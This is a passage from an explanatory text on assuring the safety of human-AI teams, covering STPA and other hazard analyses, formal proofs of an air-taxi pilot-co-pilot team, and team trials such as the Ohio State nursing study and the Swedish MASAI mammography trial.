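Engineers can identify dangerous interactions before an accident happens by doing a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. They work from the system's design and from what they know about the people who will use it. The analysis doesn't require patients, so a hospital can do it before the first trial.

The two most common methods analyze failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system or step of a process could fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. But on the ward, a patient can go unvisited even when the alert program works as specified and the nurse does what most people would do in her place. Radiotherapy departments have a similar problem.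 *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a report by American medical physicists, who attribute more errors to workflow and process than to equipment and software.

### STPA on the ward

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists typical causes, including mismatched timing, wrong assumptions between parts of the system, and poor coordination between people and automation. Analysts using STPA follow four steps and treat safety as a problem of control, in which a person or machine acts, gets information about the effect, and adjusts.

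Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, about a radiotherapy machine, lists four losses: harm to patients from treatment, other harm to patients, staff or visitors, damage to equipment, and damage to the department's reputation. Its hazards include treating the wrong patient and giving the wrong dose. On the ward, the main loss is a patient who dies or suffers lasting harm because help came too late. The hazard is that a patient is getting worse and no nurse is on the way.

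Analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The nurse controls the alert with the silence button and the patient's care through her visits. She receives the AI's ratings and the alert, and her measurements go back to the AI through the record. The ward manager sets the rules for silencing alerts but may never learn how often nurses silence them. Analysts can also write down what they assume the nurse believes and intends, such as her belief that a colleague has already gone to a patient.

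To find **unsafe control actions**, analysts consider four ways each action in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists these for "nurse silences alert".

| Type | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse leaves a false alarm sounding, and it drowns out another patient's alert |
| Given wrongly | The nurse silences the alert for a patient who is getting worse, and doesn't visit |
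| Wrong time or order | The nurse silences the alert before checking whose it is, and a colleague then calls her away |
| Wrong duration | The nurse has good reason to silence the alert, but it stays silent for hours |

The first row shows that removing the silence button wouldn't make the ward safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors in timing and duration may be especially hard to prevent when people and AI work at different speeds. The ward's AI updates a rating within a minute, while the nurse may spend ninety minutes with one patient.

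**Finding the scenarios that cause them.** Suppose the nurse visits a patient at midnight, finds him stable and silences his alert, though the AI still rates him as high risk. At three o'clock he gets worse. His rating is already high, so nothing changes on the screen and the alert stays silent. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, and the alert program has followed its rule, which sets no time limit on silencing.

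The analysts can derive a testable requirement from this scenario. If a nurse silences the alert of a patient rated high, and nobody enters new measurements for him within 30 minutes, the alert must sound again. A tester can use a simulated clock to check whether the alert is sounding after 29 and 31 minutes, with and without new measurements.

But the requirement would also add false alarms. A 30-bed ward has about 3 false high ratings a night. If each lasted eight hours and the alert returned every half-hour, the nurse would hear up to 48 extra false alarms, which would give her more reason to ignore the real ones. The analysts therefore have to repeat the steps for the changed design. They might choose a longer interval, or have the program repeat the alert only when a new measurement is overdue.

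STPA can't show whether the remedy works well enough, because it doesn't produce probabilities. In the earlier example, silenced alerts caused 4 or 5 extra misses per 1,000 patient-nights. If the ward would otherwise have 1 miss, it can accept less than 1 more. The repeated alert would therefore have to bring a nurse in time for about four in five of the patients who would otherwise be missed because of silenced alerts, and only observing nurses can show whether it does.

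Some hazards arise from how two people's actions combine. One nurse might silence an alert, intending to visit the patient, and a second nurse, hearing it stop, might assume that her colleague is on the way. If someone then calls the first nurse elsewhere, nobody visits the patient. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA review of research on air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe STPA-Teaming, an MIT extension of STPA. Analysts use it to look for unsafe combinations of actions, including gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority. The MIT team also examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to involve more complex forms of collaboration. The sample wasn't representative, but it suggests that such combinations will matter more in future.

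### Following an exchange in both directions

Analysts can also start from the points where a person and an AI exchange information. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) proposes a method that describes each team member's work as a loop of observing the situation, orienting (working out what it means), deciding and acting. The person and the AI each have a loop, and the loops connect wherever one member observes something the other has produced.

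Analysts draw the two loops side by side and mark every connection. For each one, they go through a general list of possible failures and adapt it to the job. Part of the list covers the person's intent, which means whether she uses the AI's output as its designer meant, uses it in some other way, or ignores it. Another part covers the machine's behaviour. Analysts check whether its output is accurate, whether it has a consistent bias, and whether it reports how certain it is. They also check whether it gives the same answer to the same input, whether a tiny change in the input can alter the answer drastically, and whether it copes with conditions at the edge of what it was designed for. They then trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

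Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport where an AI recommends how to fit an unexpected aircraft into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use her own plan. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

One possible failure is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. The analysts trace this failure forward to its effects and find that, after several such recommendations, she might start ignoring the AI or accept its plans without understanding them. They also trace it back to its causes and find that the AI may be working with unusual data, or that small changes in the data may keep altering the sequence. Engineers could have the AI warn her when conditions approach the limits of its design,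 while managers could train controllers and watch for unusual patterns in how often they accept its advice.

The example shows how to use the method but doesn't validate it, because the airport system is fictional and nobody compared the resulting list with one from another method. Larwood and colleagues also say their lists aren't exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing effects.

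Their idea that a design can amplify or dampen a failure is still useful on the ward. Suppose the AI rates a patient high-risk whenever his risk score exceeds 50. A score that wavers between 49 and 51 would switch the alert on and off all night. Engineers could keep the rating high until the score falls below 40, so that small fluctuations no longer send the nurse repeated alerts. In the earlier model of spreading errors, this would lower R, the number of further errors each error triggers.

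### Proving properties of a team

A formal model is a description precise enough for mathematical proof. Engineers can use it to check whether a property holds in every situation the model allows. In a NASA-funded project, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues modelled an air taxi flown by a human pilot with an automated co-pilot (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021).

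The aircraft determines its position with GPS, a laser scanner and motion sensors. Tall buildings can disturb the GPS. The co-pilot treats a sensor as reliable if its position roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. If the sensor in use fails this check, the co-pilot warns the pilot and recommends another. The pilot agrees or disagrees, and makes the final decision.

The model includes the pilot, the co-pilot, the sensors and the messages between them. The researchers proved nine properties of this team. According to one, the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if

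- the pilot has rejected the co-pilot's warning,
- the sensor has only just become unreliable, or
- no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

The proof holds if the co-pilot and the pilot both behave as modeled. The researchers checked the co-pilot by translating its program into a form that another program could verify. They couldn't do this for the pilot, so they assumed that he answers every warning promptly. They put his "requirements" in quotation marks because engineers can't impose requirements on a person as they can on software. Another of the nine properties, that the pilot responds to warnings, repeats this assumption.

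When it assessed the 737 MAX, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond promptly. The air taxi project at least states this assumption, so someone can test it in a simulator. The 2021 paper left late and missing responses to future work, and the project's leader, Davis, reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team later analysed delayed responses. The definition of reliability also has a weakness, because it would count two sensors as reliable if they agreed on the same wrong position.

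The work exposed nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the requirements for the co-pilot and the pilot. For example, the co-pilot could recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable. A wrongly declared variable also made the verification program accept properties that should have failed. The researchers found and corrected the mistake, but it shows that a proof can also give false confidence.

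Neogi and colleagues later added a function that learns when the pilot wants a warning about a doubtful sensor. One requirement in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) is that similar warnings become more likely after the pilot agrees with one. They report that the co-pilot's preferences settled after about 35 practice rounds with scripted answers, but that different starting values could lead to different final thresholds. They also proved that the learning version meets its requirements, though the proofs don't show what it would learn from a tired pilot's answers.

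### Using methods to check one another

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) combines a formal model, a simulation and trials with people to find out how often a robot succeeds in handing an object to a co-worker. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking the right way, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object.

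| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Trials with people | 88% | not applicable |

The first results differed because both models were wrong. The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object. The simulated robot dropped it in about 20% of attempts, whereas the real one dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests. The formal model also let the robot keep taking sensor readings until one was right, although in the trials a failed sensor could spoil the whole handover.

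The three figures agree in the end, but they don't confirm one another independently, because the researchers had adjusted both models to match the failure rates in the trials. The earlier disagreements were more informative, since each helped the researchers find a mistake.

The simulation also revealed a software crash that occurred once in 500 simulated handovers but never in the 100 trials. If the real rate were the same, 100 trials would have about an 82% chance of missing it. The robot also broke its speed limit while resetting in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, which the formal model could not detect because it did not include speeds.

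One important requirement is that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready. None of the three methods tested this properly. The ten volunteers had practised and were trying to succeed, so they were ready in every trial. The simulation used the robot's own sensors to determine readiness, so it couldn't reveal a sensor mistake. In the formal model, the robot had a 100% chance of meeting the requirement, but the model assumed that the sensors never report a person as ready when she isn't. The trials provided no evidence for that assumption because every volunteer was ready.

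### Do the newer methods find more?

The most direct comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which divided a class of 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group had to derive software safety requirements for three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision warning system TCAS), using STPA on one, FMEA on another and fault trees on the third.

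| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Minutes needed | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The shares in the first row add up to 100% because the researchers divided each method's count by the total from all three. STPA's 44% is therefore not its share of all necessary requirements, because nobody knows how many there are. Each group also handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison uses nine lists written by beginners.

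Experts have found hazards with STPA late in a project. The Department of Defense describes a team that analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the human and the machine were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been dangerous. This is good evidence that the earlier processes had missed something, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from STPA, since a second look with another method might also have found new issues.

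Hazard analysis methods count different things, so their totals are hard to compare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses. Three-quarters used FMEA and a tenth used STPA. One study applied both methods to the same kind of treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. A single failure mode may correspond to several scenarios, so STPA didn't necessarily find more hazards.

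Results from other fields are mixed. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, two comparisons for autonomous ships concluded that STPA covers the most important hazards. A comparison of four methods on automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in each. Several researchers recommend combining STPA with an older method.

STPA may also need changes for AI that learns from data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that an extended version, DeepSTPA, found additional hazards by also examining how developers train the AI. DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer than ordinary STPA, and its creators made the comparison themselves.

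This evidence gives a certifier good reason to ask for STPA in addition to FMEA, but little reason to accept it as a replacement. The comparisons count hazards or requirements on paper and do not measure how many injuries the analyses prevented.

### Missing hazards and simplified people

The Department of Defense warns that the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise. In Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, one analysis of the Halcyon radiotherapy machine listed 144 unsafe control actions and 385 scenarios, while another listed 110 and 254. The analysts may have covered different parts of the treatment, but a certifier who saw only the shorter list would have no obvious sign that a longer one was possible.

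FMEA has the same problem, and its risk scores can make it worse. In a study at three treatment centres, one centre rated 22 of its 135 failure modes as high-risk, and another rated 110 of its 146. Real differences between the centres may explain part of the gap. Hindmarsh and colleagues also found that the recommended remedies tended to increase the department's workload, which can create new hazards.

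The people in these models are much simpler than real ones. The air taxi's pilot can only agree or disagree, so the model leaves out pilots who misread a warning or save the aircraft by improvising. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no set procedure for the malfunction. An engineer who relies on the simplified model might automate a task without noticing that pilots need to do it to stay aware of such problems.

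More detailed models can represent workload. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of drone deliveries in which one drone had a failing battery, and varied who monitored what and when. No arrangement detected the problem perfectly. Monitoring took time, and busy team members postponed it until it was too late. Even with these models, modelers still have to decide in advance which tasks and distractions to include in the simulation.

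A proof has the same limit. Researchers at Iowa State University, whose work Neogi and colleagues also review, point out that engineers can't trust a model-based safety result if the model omits a dangerous scenario. They developed another extension, STPA+, to look for such omissions before the proof begins. STPA+ makes omissions less likely but can't show that none remain.

Checklists help find hazards, but they leave gaps. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) argue that current requirements concentrate on technical correctness and don't adequately cover teamwork. They sorted 361 requirements from standards and research into 21 categories, including how team members share information and who has authority. When they tried the categories on 448 requirements from other sources, 36 (8%) didn't fit.

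A hospital could have two teams of analysts look for hazards separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain. But like separate teams of programmers, the two teams will probably overlook the same difficult cases, so the number remaining is likely to be higher.

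Engineers using MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, rate hazards by the severity and probability of the resulting harm. *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from CRUSER, a robotics programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, says that current assurance methods such as this standard do not meet the challenge of advanced human-machine teams. It also says that no existing method connects the safety properties people want from a whole system to software or control requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams.

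CRUSER's summary describes a research problem and gives no evidence for these claims. The second claim is too sweeping, because the air taxi project made this connection for a small team, though only by assuming how the pilot behaves. The criticism of the standard is easier to support. To rate the risk that a nurse silences an alert about a patient who is getting worse, engineers need to know how often nurses would do this, and they can only guess until someone has watched nurses work with the AI.

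## Testing people and AI together

In a team trial, real users and the AI do a task together, and testers measure their joint result. A hospital can use such a trial to find out how often nurses miss an emergency that the AI has rated low priority.

### Running a team trial

Suppose the emergency department runs a trial. The testers first recruit a representative sample of the nurses who will use the AI, including new staff, night staff and nurses who dislike the system. Volunteers alone would probably be keener on it than average. The recruits get the same training and practice that the hospital plans to give all its nurses.

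The testers then choose some cases where the AI's rating is clearly right, some where it is borderline, and some where it is wrong. The wrong ratings should include some that are too urgent as well as some that are not urgent enough, because a nurse who sends a patient with a sprained ankle to the front of the queue delays somebody else. Nurses also assess the same cases without the AI. No nurse should see a case twice, so half of them see case A with the AI and case B without it, and the other half do the reverse.

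Before the trial begins, the hospital sets the limit the team has to meet, so that nobody can choose a lenient one afterwards. During the trial, the testers record whether each emergency patient reaches a doctor in time. When the AI is wrong, they also record whether anyone notices, who does, and how long it takes. A nurse who accepts a low rating but returns to the patient ten minutes later has recovered from the error, and the hospital needs to know how often that happens.

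Finally, the testers report each condition separately. With the invented figures used earlier for this department, the results would look like this:

| AI's rating of the emergency | Nurses miss without the AI | Nurses miss with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right (high urgency) | 4.8% | 1% |
| Wrong (low urgency) | 15% | 60% |
| All emergencies, in their usual proportions | 5% | 2.18% |

The certifier needs the separate rows because the low total depends on the AI being wrong only 2% of the time. If a new kind of patient raised that error rate to 10% and the nurses kept the same habits, the team would miss 6.9% of emergencies and do worse than nurses alone.

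### The Ohio State nursing study

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have run trials of this kind since 2020 under the name Joint Activity Testing. They published their largest trial in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and explained it for general readers in the AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

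The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they took the role of staff who monitor patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases on a screen that showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers used four versions of the display:

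- no help from the AI
- the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes from the AI that marked relevant data
- both the prediction and the notes

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without the AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

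These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they told the two groups of patients apart without the AI. Suppose that, without it, their concern averages 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. If a correct prediction raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 9, the change is half the gap, so they have done 50% better. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3, the change equals the whole gap, so they have done 100% worse and are no more concerned about the emergency patient than they would normally be about a non-emergency patient. At 120% worse, their concern drops to 2.2, below the average for non-emergency patients.

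A fall of more than 100% therefore doesn't mean that participants made more than twice as many mistakes. The study also doesn't give a rate of missed patients, because rating concern is different from deciding whether to act. A drop in concern from 7 to 3 affects the patient only if the nurse would have acted at 7 but not at 3.

Participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when they saw misleading AI predictions on cases they handled easily alone. The algorithm struggled with these cases, so the participants and the AI had seemed able to cover for each other.

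Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, even when the marked data didn't support the prediction. Notes without a prediction both helped and hurt, as predictions did, but less. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was right. The researchers concluded that the AI had changed how participants assessed patients, and that participants hadn't tried less hard or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to pay more attention won't solve the problem.

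An average could easily have hidden all this. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that every prediction is either very good or very misleading, with effects at the middle of each range, a gain of 60% or a loss of 108%. The average effect would be positive as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. If 2% were misleading, the average improvement would be about 57%.

More than 460 people took part, so it is unlikely that a few unusual participants produced the result. The greater weakness is that they all rated the same ten patients. The study provides good evidence about how people responded to those patients, but much less about how they would respond to others. A different ten might have given a noticeably different range.

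Joint Activity Testing is partly meant to deal with this problem. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that testers measure how the team performs as its task gets harder, to estimate how it would respond to situations they didn't test. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes graphs of joint performance against difficulty that testers use to look for brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance. If results worsen steadily as predictions become more misleading, a tester can reasonably estimate performance between the tested levels. Estimates beyond the hardest tested case are much riskier, because a team may perform steadily up to some level of difficulty and then collapse. Testers also have to decide what counts as harder, since a case that is hard for the AI may be easy for a nurse.

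### Measures of team performance

Testers can also measure how a team works, which helps explain a bad result. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends measuring accuracy, response time, how well the team carries out the human's instructions, and how promptly its members share information. It also recommends measuring situational awareness, or whether people notice what is happening, understand it and can anticipate what comes next. In a simulator, a tester could pause the exercise, blank the screen and ask the nurse which patient is most likely to get worse. The guidebook advises testers to account for stress, workload and fatigue. It acknowledges that these measures assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress.

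None of these measures can replace the joint result. A nurse may fully understand the situation and still have no time to reach the patient. Users' opinions are even less reliable. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

A test's result also depends on whether it counts the errors people catch or the errors that mislead them. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos, then asked experts how much they agreed with the output. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The second figure is necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. But few of the undetected errors changed the experts' own ratings. The experts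 revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a wrong output and 17% after seeing a correct one. Their reluctance to revise limited the harm from the AI's mistakes and probably also the benefit from its good advice.

### How many AI errors a trial needs

The emergency department's AI rates 2% of emergencies too low. If a trial used 1,000 emergencies from ordinary work, only about 20 would come with a wrong rating. Suppose the nurses miss 12 of those 20, or 60%. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

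1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%, which is hardly precise enough for a hospital to base a decision on.

Testers can instead use error seeding, in which they include many more cases where the AI is wrong. With 500 wrong ratings, the margin of error shrinks to about 4 points.

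A seeded trial exaggerates the total, however. If 500 of the 1,000 emergencies have wrong ratings, the nurses will miss about 30% of them all. The testers correct this by weighting each condition by its share of real use:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.18%.

Seeding doesn't necessarily make this total more precise. The nurses missed 5 of the 500 emergencies that the AI rated correctly, so the 1% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Correct ratings make up 98% of real use, so almost all of that uncertainty carries over to the total. Reducing the total's margin to about 0.2 points would take roughly 10,000 correctly rated emergencies. Testers should therefore seed heavily if they want to know how nurses handle the AI's errors, but use mostly correct ratings if they want the total. With these figures, the total is most precise when about one rating in eleven is wrong.

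These margins are also correct only if the cases are independent. If 50 nurses each see ten wrong ratings, and the within-nurse correlation is 0.2 as before, the 500 cases give about as much information as 179 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4 points to 7.

The AI's own past mistakes are the best source of errors. To collect 500 of them, the hospital would need records of about 25,000 emergencies. It could instead show 50 real mistakes to ten nurses each. This requires fewer records but covers fewer kinds of mistake. Testers can also invent errors, but nurses may find these easier or harder to spot than real ones, which would make the weighted total wrong.

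### When planted errors change the users

Weighting corrects the proportions in a seeded trial, but it doesn't correct for changes in the nurses' behaviour. If nurses keep finding that the AI is wrong, they will probably rely on it less than they would in real use.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

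Working with diagrams is very different from emergency medicine, and even the lowest error rate, 10%, was five times that of the department's AI. But if nurses also trust an AI less when it makes more errors, a trial seeded with many errors will distort both rates in the calculation. The nurses should catch more of the AI's errors, so the trial would measure a miss rate below the true 60%. They should also dismiss more of its correct ratings, which would push the 1% too high.

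People may also find more of what they are looking for when it is common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the radiologists' cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

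The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. But Evans and colleagues think people would have tried harder with what seemed to be real patients, which should have reduced misses in the clinic. If planted AI errors had an effect of the same size, nurses in a trial would miss 24% of the AI's errors when the true figure was 60%, and the weighted total would be 1.46% instead of 2.18%.

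Testers can avoid much of this by planting errors slowly during real work. In one study, none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, though all had agreed to take part. Many airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of prohibited items to X-rays of passengers' bags.

The method suits work in which people read images, because testers can invent a patient for each image. Evans and colleagues gave their invented patients false names and record numbers, and told a radiologist the truth if she tried to file an abnormal report. Testers can't do this on a ward, where the patients are real. If they showed a nurse a false low rating for a patient, somebody else would have to watch that patient and step in, and the nurse might notice.

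A trial that plants errors at a low rate also takes much longer to collect enough of them. Testers could first plant many errors in a simulator to find the cases that mislead nurses, then plant errors at a low rate to estimate how often nurses miss them in practice.

### Simulators, mixed tests and trials in real use

In a simulator, testers can show nurses dangerous errors without risk to patients, repeat the same situation with many nurses, and stop to ask questions. But the simulation has to respond to what the nurse does. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) makes this point about spacecraft software. Engineers often test it on recorded data, which can't show how its decisions affect what happens next. The Ohio State study used historical cases, so it had the same limitation. A participant who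 dismissed a patient didn't see him get worse an hour later, so the study couldn't measure how quickly people recover from an error.

Military testers often combine real and simulated elements in what they call live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real people and equipment in real surroundings. Virtual elements are simulated environments and systems, which real people often operate. Constructive elements are computer models of other people, equipment or events. A hospital could have two nurses use the AI on a training ward while software simulates thirty patients, the doctors and other wards. Testers could see how the nurses cope when four patients need help at once, without staffing an entire hospital.

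The Department of Defense suggests starting mainly with models and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures. It warns that the simulation may not represent reality accurately, that connecting the parts is technically difficult, and that the tools can be expensive. A simulated doctor who always answers his phone would also overstate how well the team recovers from errors.

A randomised trial in real use assigns patients by chance to either staff with the AI or usual care. The patients, workload and interruptions are real, and random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from the AI. But testers can't control which errors the AI makes or when, and they may need a very large trial if harm is rare.

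The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on the outcome it measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which an AI pointed out possible growths to doctors during colonoscopies. With the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Because adenomas are common, 685 patients were enough to show a difference. The trial didn't measure whether fewer patients developed bowel cancer or died of it, which would have taken many more patients and years of follow-up.

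### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial in Sweden tested a team of radiologists and AI in practice, and the team did well. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI estimated each woman's risk, sent her mammogram to either one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

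Earlier analyses had shown that the AI-supported teams found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual screening, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. But many mammograms now had only one reader, so the teams might also have been missing more cancers. To check, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

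Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse than usual screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported teams passed. Lund University, which led the trial, announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the usual-screening group had 93, but a difference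 of that size could easily be due to chance.

The share of cancers found at screening did rise significantly. According to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, the AI-supported teams found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than standard screening found, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in their group over the following two years. Some of the other 65 extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next round, and finding those early could help the women. Others may never have caused harm. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

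Even so, MASAI comes much closer to supporting a certificate than tests of the AI alone could. The researchers specified the team, the task and the limit, and measured the joint result on real patients. The division of work may have helped, since when the AI replaces one of two radiologists, the other still reads the mammogram herself. But the rate of interval cancers doesn't show how radiologists behave when the AI is wrong. A cancer could go undetected because the AI gave it a low risk score, or because a radiologist dismissed a correct mark from the AI.

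The result also reflects Swedish conditions. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian company that makes AI for radiology, told the Press Trust of India that the programme had standardised equipment and experienced radiologists. India has no national screening programme, and image quality varies greatly between hospitals, so he expects the AI to need further testing there. England is running its own trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the trial will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

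### What team trials cost and miss

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and a developer may replace an AI several times in that time. Simulator trials are much faster, but they still take up the time of staff hospitals are usually short of. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and requires considerable planning and expertise. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide to make the testing easier, so that developers can run trials while changes to the AI are still cheap.

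Testers often recruit few people to save money. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. A group that small can easily include nobody with an uncommon but dangerous habit, such as never opening a low-rated chart.

Testers also often recruit people who are easier to find than experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used members of the public or online workers. About a third of the studies only simulated the AI. The nursing students in the Ohio State study were much closer to the intended users, and the researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience. But with only 12 licensed nurses, they had little evidence about how experienced nurses differ from students. They argue that experience doesn't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.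 In the mammogram experiment described earlier, though, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. A hospital that wants to certify a team of experienced nurses should therefore test experienced nurses.

People may also behave differently because they are in a trial. They know that someone is watching, they have few interruptions, and a mistake in a simulator hurts nobody. These conditions could make them more or less careful than usual. Short trials can't show how habits develop over months of mostly correct ratings. A hospital can reduce these problems by repeating the trial with nurses who have used the AI for some time, but that requires letting them use it before the evidence is complete.

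Even a large trial will miss some rare situations, and testers can't include one that nobody has imagined. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore warn that fixing each failure found in a trial isn't enough, because others will remain and a fix can introduce new ones. They recommend that trials also help people learn to recognise and recover from unexpected AI failures. Testers could measure how well nurses do this by including a few kinds of error not covered in their training.

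## Writing the safety argument and limiting what is approved

By now the hospital may have test results for the AI, a list of hazards and the results of a team trial. A certifier still has to decide whether this evidence supports the claim that the ward's nurses and AI miss fewer than 2 patients per 1,000 patient-nights. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to the claim so that others can check it. Standards and regulations require such cases in several industries, including cars, railway signalling, nuclear power and defence (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024).

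### From a claim to its evidence

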